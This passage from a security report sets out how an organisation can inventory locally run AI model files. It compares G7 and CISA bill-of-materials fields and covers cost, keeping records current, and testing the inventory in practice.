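The inventory also has to let the company establish that no other machine is affected. Under CISA's guidance for SBOMs, a reader should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability in a component doesn't affect them if the component isn't listed. This works only if the search covered every machine. If the last scan found two affected machines but 12 laptops were switched off, the company doesn't know whether those 12 are affected.

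### Comparison with official lists

The closest official equivalent to this record is *Software Bill of Materials for AI* (May 2026), from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group. It has 50 elements in seven groups, covering the document itself, the AI system, its models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. CISA's list of 17 data fields, published on 29 July 2026, applies to all software. Neither creates a legal duty, although CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM).

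| Information | G7 list for AI | CISA's general list |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model file | Yes | Yes |
| Separate hashes for tensors and template | Possible, but no specific field | No specific field |
| Producer | One or more | Exactly one |
| Commit | Allowed as an identifier | Allowed as an identifier |
| Base model | In the model's description | No specific field |
| Licence | Yes | Yes |
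| Training data | Ten elements | No |
| Runtime | Under infrastructure | As a component |
| Machine, path and local owner | No | No |
| Download date | No | No |
| Local checks and decision | No | No |

The producer field in rules for ordinary software is an awkward fit for model files. CISA wants one producer for each component, so that two components with the same name can't be confused. For a four-bit copy of Llama, that could mean naming either Meta or the converter, but not both. The G7 group allows several producers and gives companies involved in training and fine-tuning as examples, but it doesn't mention the people who quantise a model. Separate fields for the base model and the converter avoid the problem.

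CISA's guidance allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code, though it permits including security-relevant ones such as configuration files. An SBOM that follows the guidance could easily omit a chat template stored in a separate file, so anyone who asks a supplier for an SBOM should specifically ask for the template and its hash.

The G7 group considered adding an element for how much autonomy an AI system has, since this would help estimate the damage from a compromise. It left this out because countries may address autonomy in other ways, including through safety rules. For someone managing local models, the reason to include it outweighs the reason to omit it. In the invented incident, command-line access determined which machine came first.

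CISA describes two file formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, as widely used for SBOMs. An organisation can use either to record the information in a form other software can read. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, and SPDX 3.0 has a set of fields for AI. Both can record hashes, licences and the relationship between a model and its base. An organisation could keep its list of files in one of these formats to exchange with others, and its list of copies in the system it already uses to track computers. A spreadsheet is enough to start with, provided the hashes are complete.

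### The joint government guidance

ASD's ACSC (2025), Australia's cyber security centre, first published its AI supply-chain guidance on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. The US National Security Agency, one of several partner agencies, issued the guidance in March 2026.

The guidance doesn't prescribe which fields to record, but it supports the same approach. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition published by NCSC-NZ, advises organisations to require and maintain bills of materials for both AI and ordinary software. It also recommends keeping a registry of verified, tested and approved model versions, and testing each new version before using it. That registry is close to the list of distinct files described above, but it doesn't include the list of copies. Without that list, an organisation may know that it has withdrawn its approval of a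 version but not which machines still have it.

### What a supplier's document can't cover

A supplier writes an SBOM for a release, but most of what matters in an incident happens afterwards. The supplier doesn't know that somebody saved the file as `support-bot.gguf`, which version of llama.cpp opens it, or that an agent can use it to run commands. In the invented incident, no document from example-quants could have covered the file on Server 3, because the company had made that version itself.

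An SBOM from Meta, like a developer's signature, would cover the weights Meta released but not a converter's copy of them. Converters rarely publish this much detail about their own files.

Even an accurate SBOM can describe a malicious file. The thief who took over the example-quants account could have published a correct SBOM for the malicious file, with the right hash and a valid list of components. The company could have detected the change only by comparing that hash with the one it had recorded in September.

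Supplier documents are still useful for information that local checks cannot recover, such as the training data and fine-tuning methods. The local record should link to these documents and show whether each fact came from the supplier or from the organisation's own tests.

### Cost

Twenty-one fields may seem excessive for a file that somebody downloaded to try out for an afternoon. But the cost depends mostly on the number of distinct files, not the number of copies. The SentinelLABS scans found an average of about four models on each host by the autumn. If an organisation has 100 machines with four models each, it has 400 copies. Suppose these are copies of 60 distinct files, and that a person needs 20 minutes to review each one:

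60 × 20 minutes = 20 hours

That is half a week's work at first, and less afterwards because only new files need review. Reviewing every copy separately would take more than 130 hours. The estimate depends on how varied the files are, and a research group whose members download new models every day would need much longer. Such a group could keep its experiments on an isolated machine and review only the files that leave it.

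Someone with three models on one laptop can use a text file instead of a database. The file lists each model's full-file hash, source address, download date and runtime version, and takes a few minutes to write. It would have been enough to check for all five malicious models that Düzgün found.

### Records that go out of date

An inventory can go out of date as soon as the scan ends. People add and remove machines and install new programs, and a model can gain permissions that nobody recorded. This is a good argument against compiling the inventory by hand once a year.

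A file's hashes, format and template will be the same in five years, but its path, owner, runtime version and permissions can change on any day. A weekly script can refresh most of these without reading the files in full, by looking for new files and for changes in size or date. It should still rehash everything periodically, because an intruder can change a file and then restore its old date.

Each record also needs the date of the last successful scan. If no scan succeeds for a fixed period, perhaps a month, the changeable fields should revert to "unknown" and be treated like any other unknown value. Otherwise a laptop that left the office network months ago will still look safe.

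### Lists that nobody uses

A more serious objection is that organisations will produce the inventory to satisfy an auditor and then ignore it. The G7 group accepts that an SBOM alone doesn't improve security and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Without automatic alerts for model files, somebody has to read the security reports and search for the hashes.

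Rapid7's scan suggests that the objection is realistic. Every server in it already had a list of its models, which the owner could display with one command. Yet some of the strangers' markers dated from June and were still there in November, so for five months either nobody had looked or somebody had looked and done nothing.

Outsiders appear to take inventory of model servers they find on the internet. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy model servers that the company Vectoral put online in late October 2026. Over four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, and the first malicious request arrived within five hours. Roughly three-quarters of the requests were for information about the server, such as its models and software versions. Only about 6% of the addresses ever requested text from a model.

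An inventory would give an intruder the same information for the whole organisation and show which agents can run commands, so only the people who need it should have access. It shouldn't be stored on a server that it describes.

The simplest way to test an inventory is to practise using it. Twice a year, someone can pick a file that they know is on several machines, rename one copy, and ask a colleague to find every copy by its hash. If the colleague takes a day and misses the renamed copy, the organisation learns of the problem without suffering an attack. The exercise is also likely to show which fields nobody uses, so the organisation can stop collecting them.
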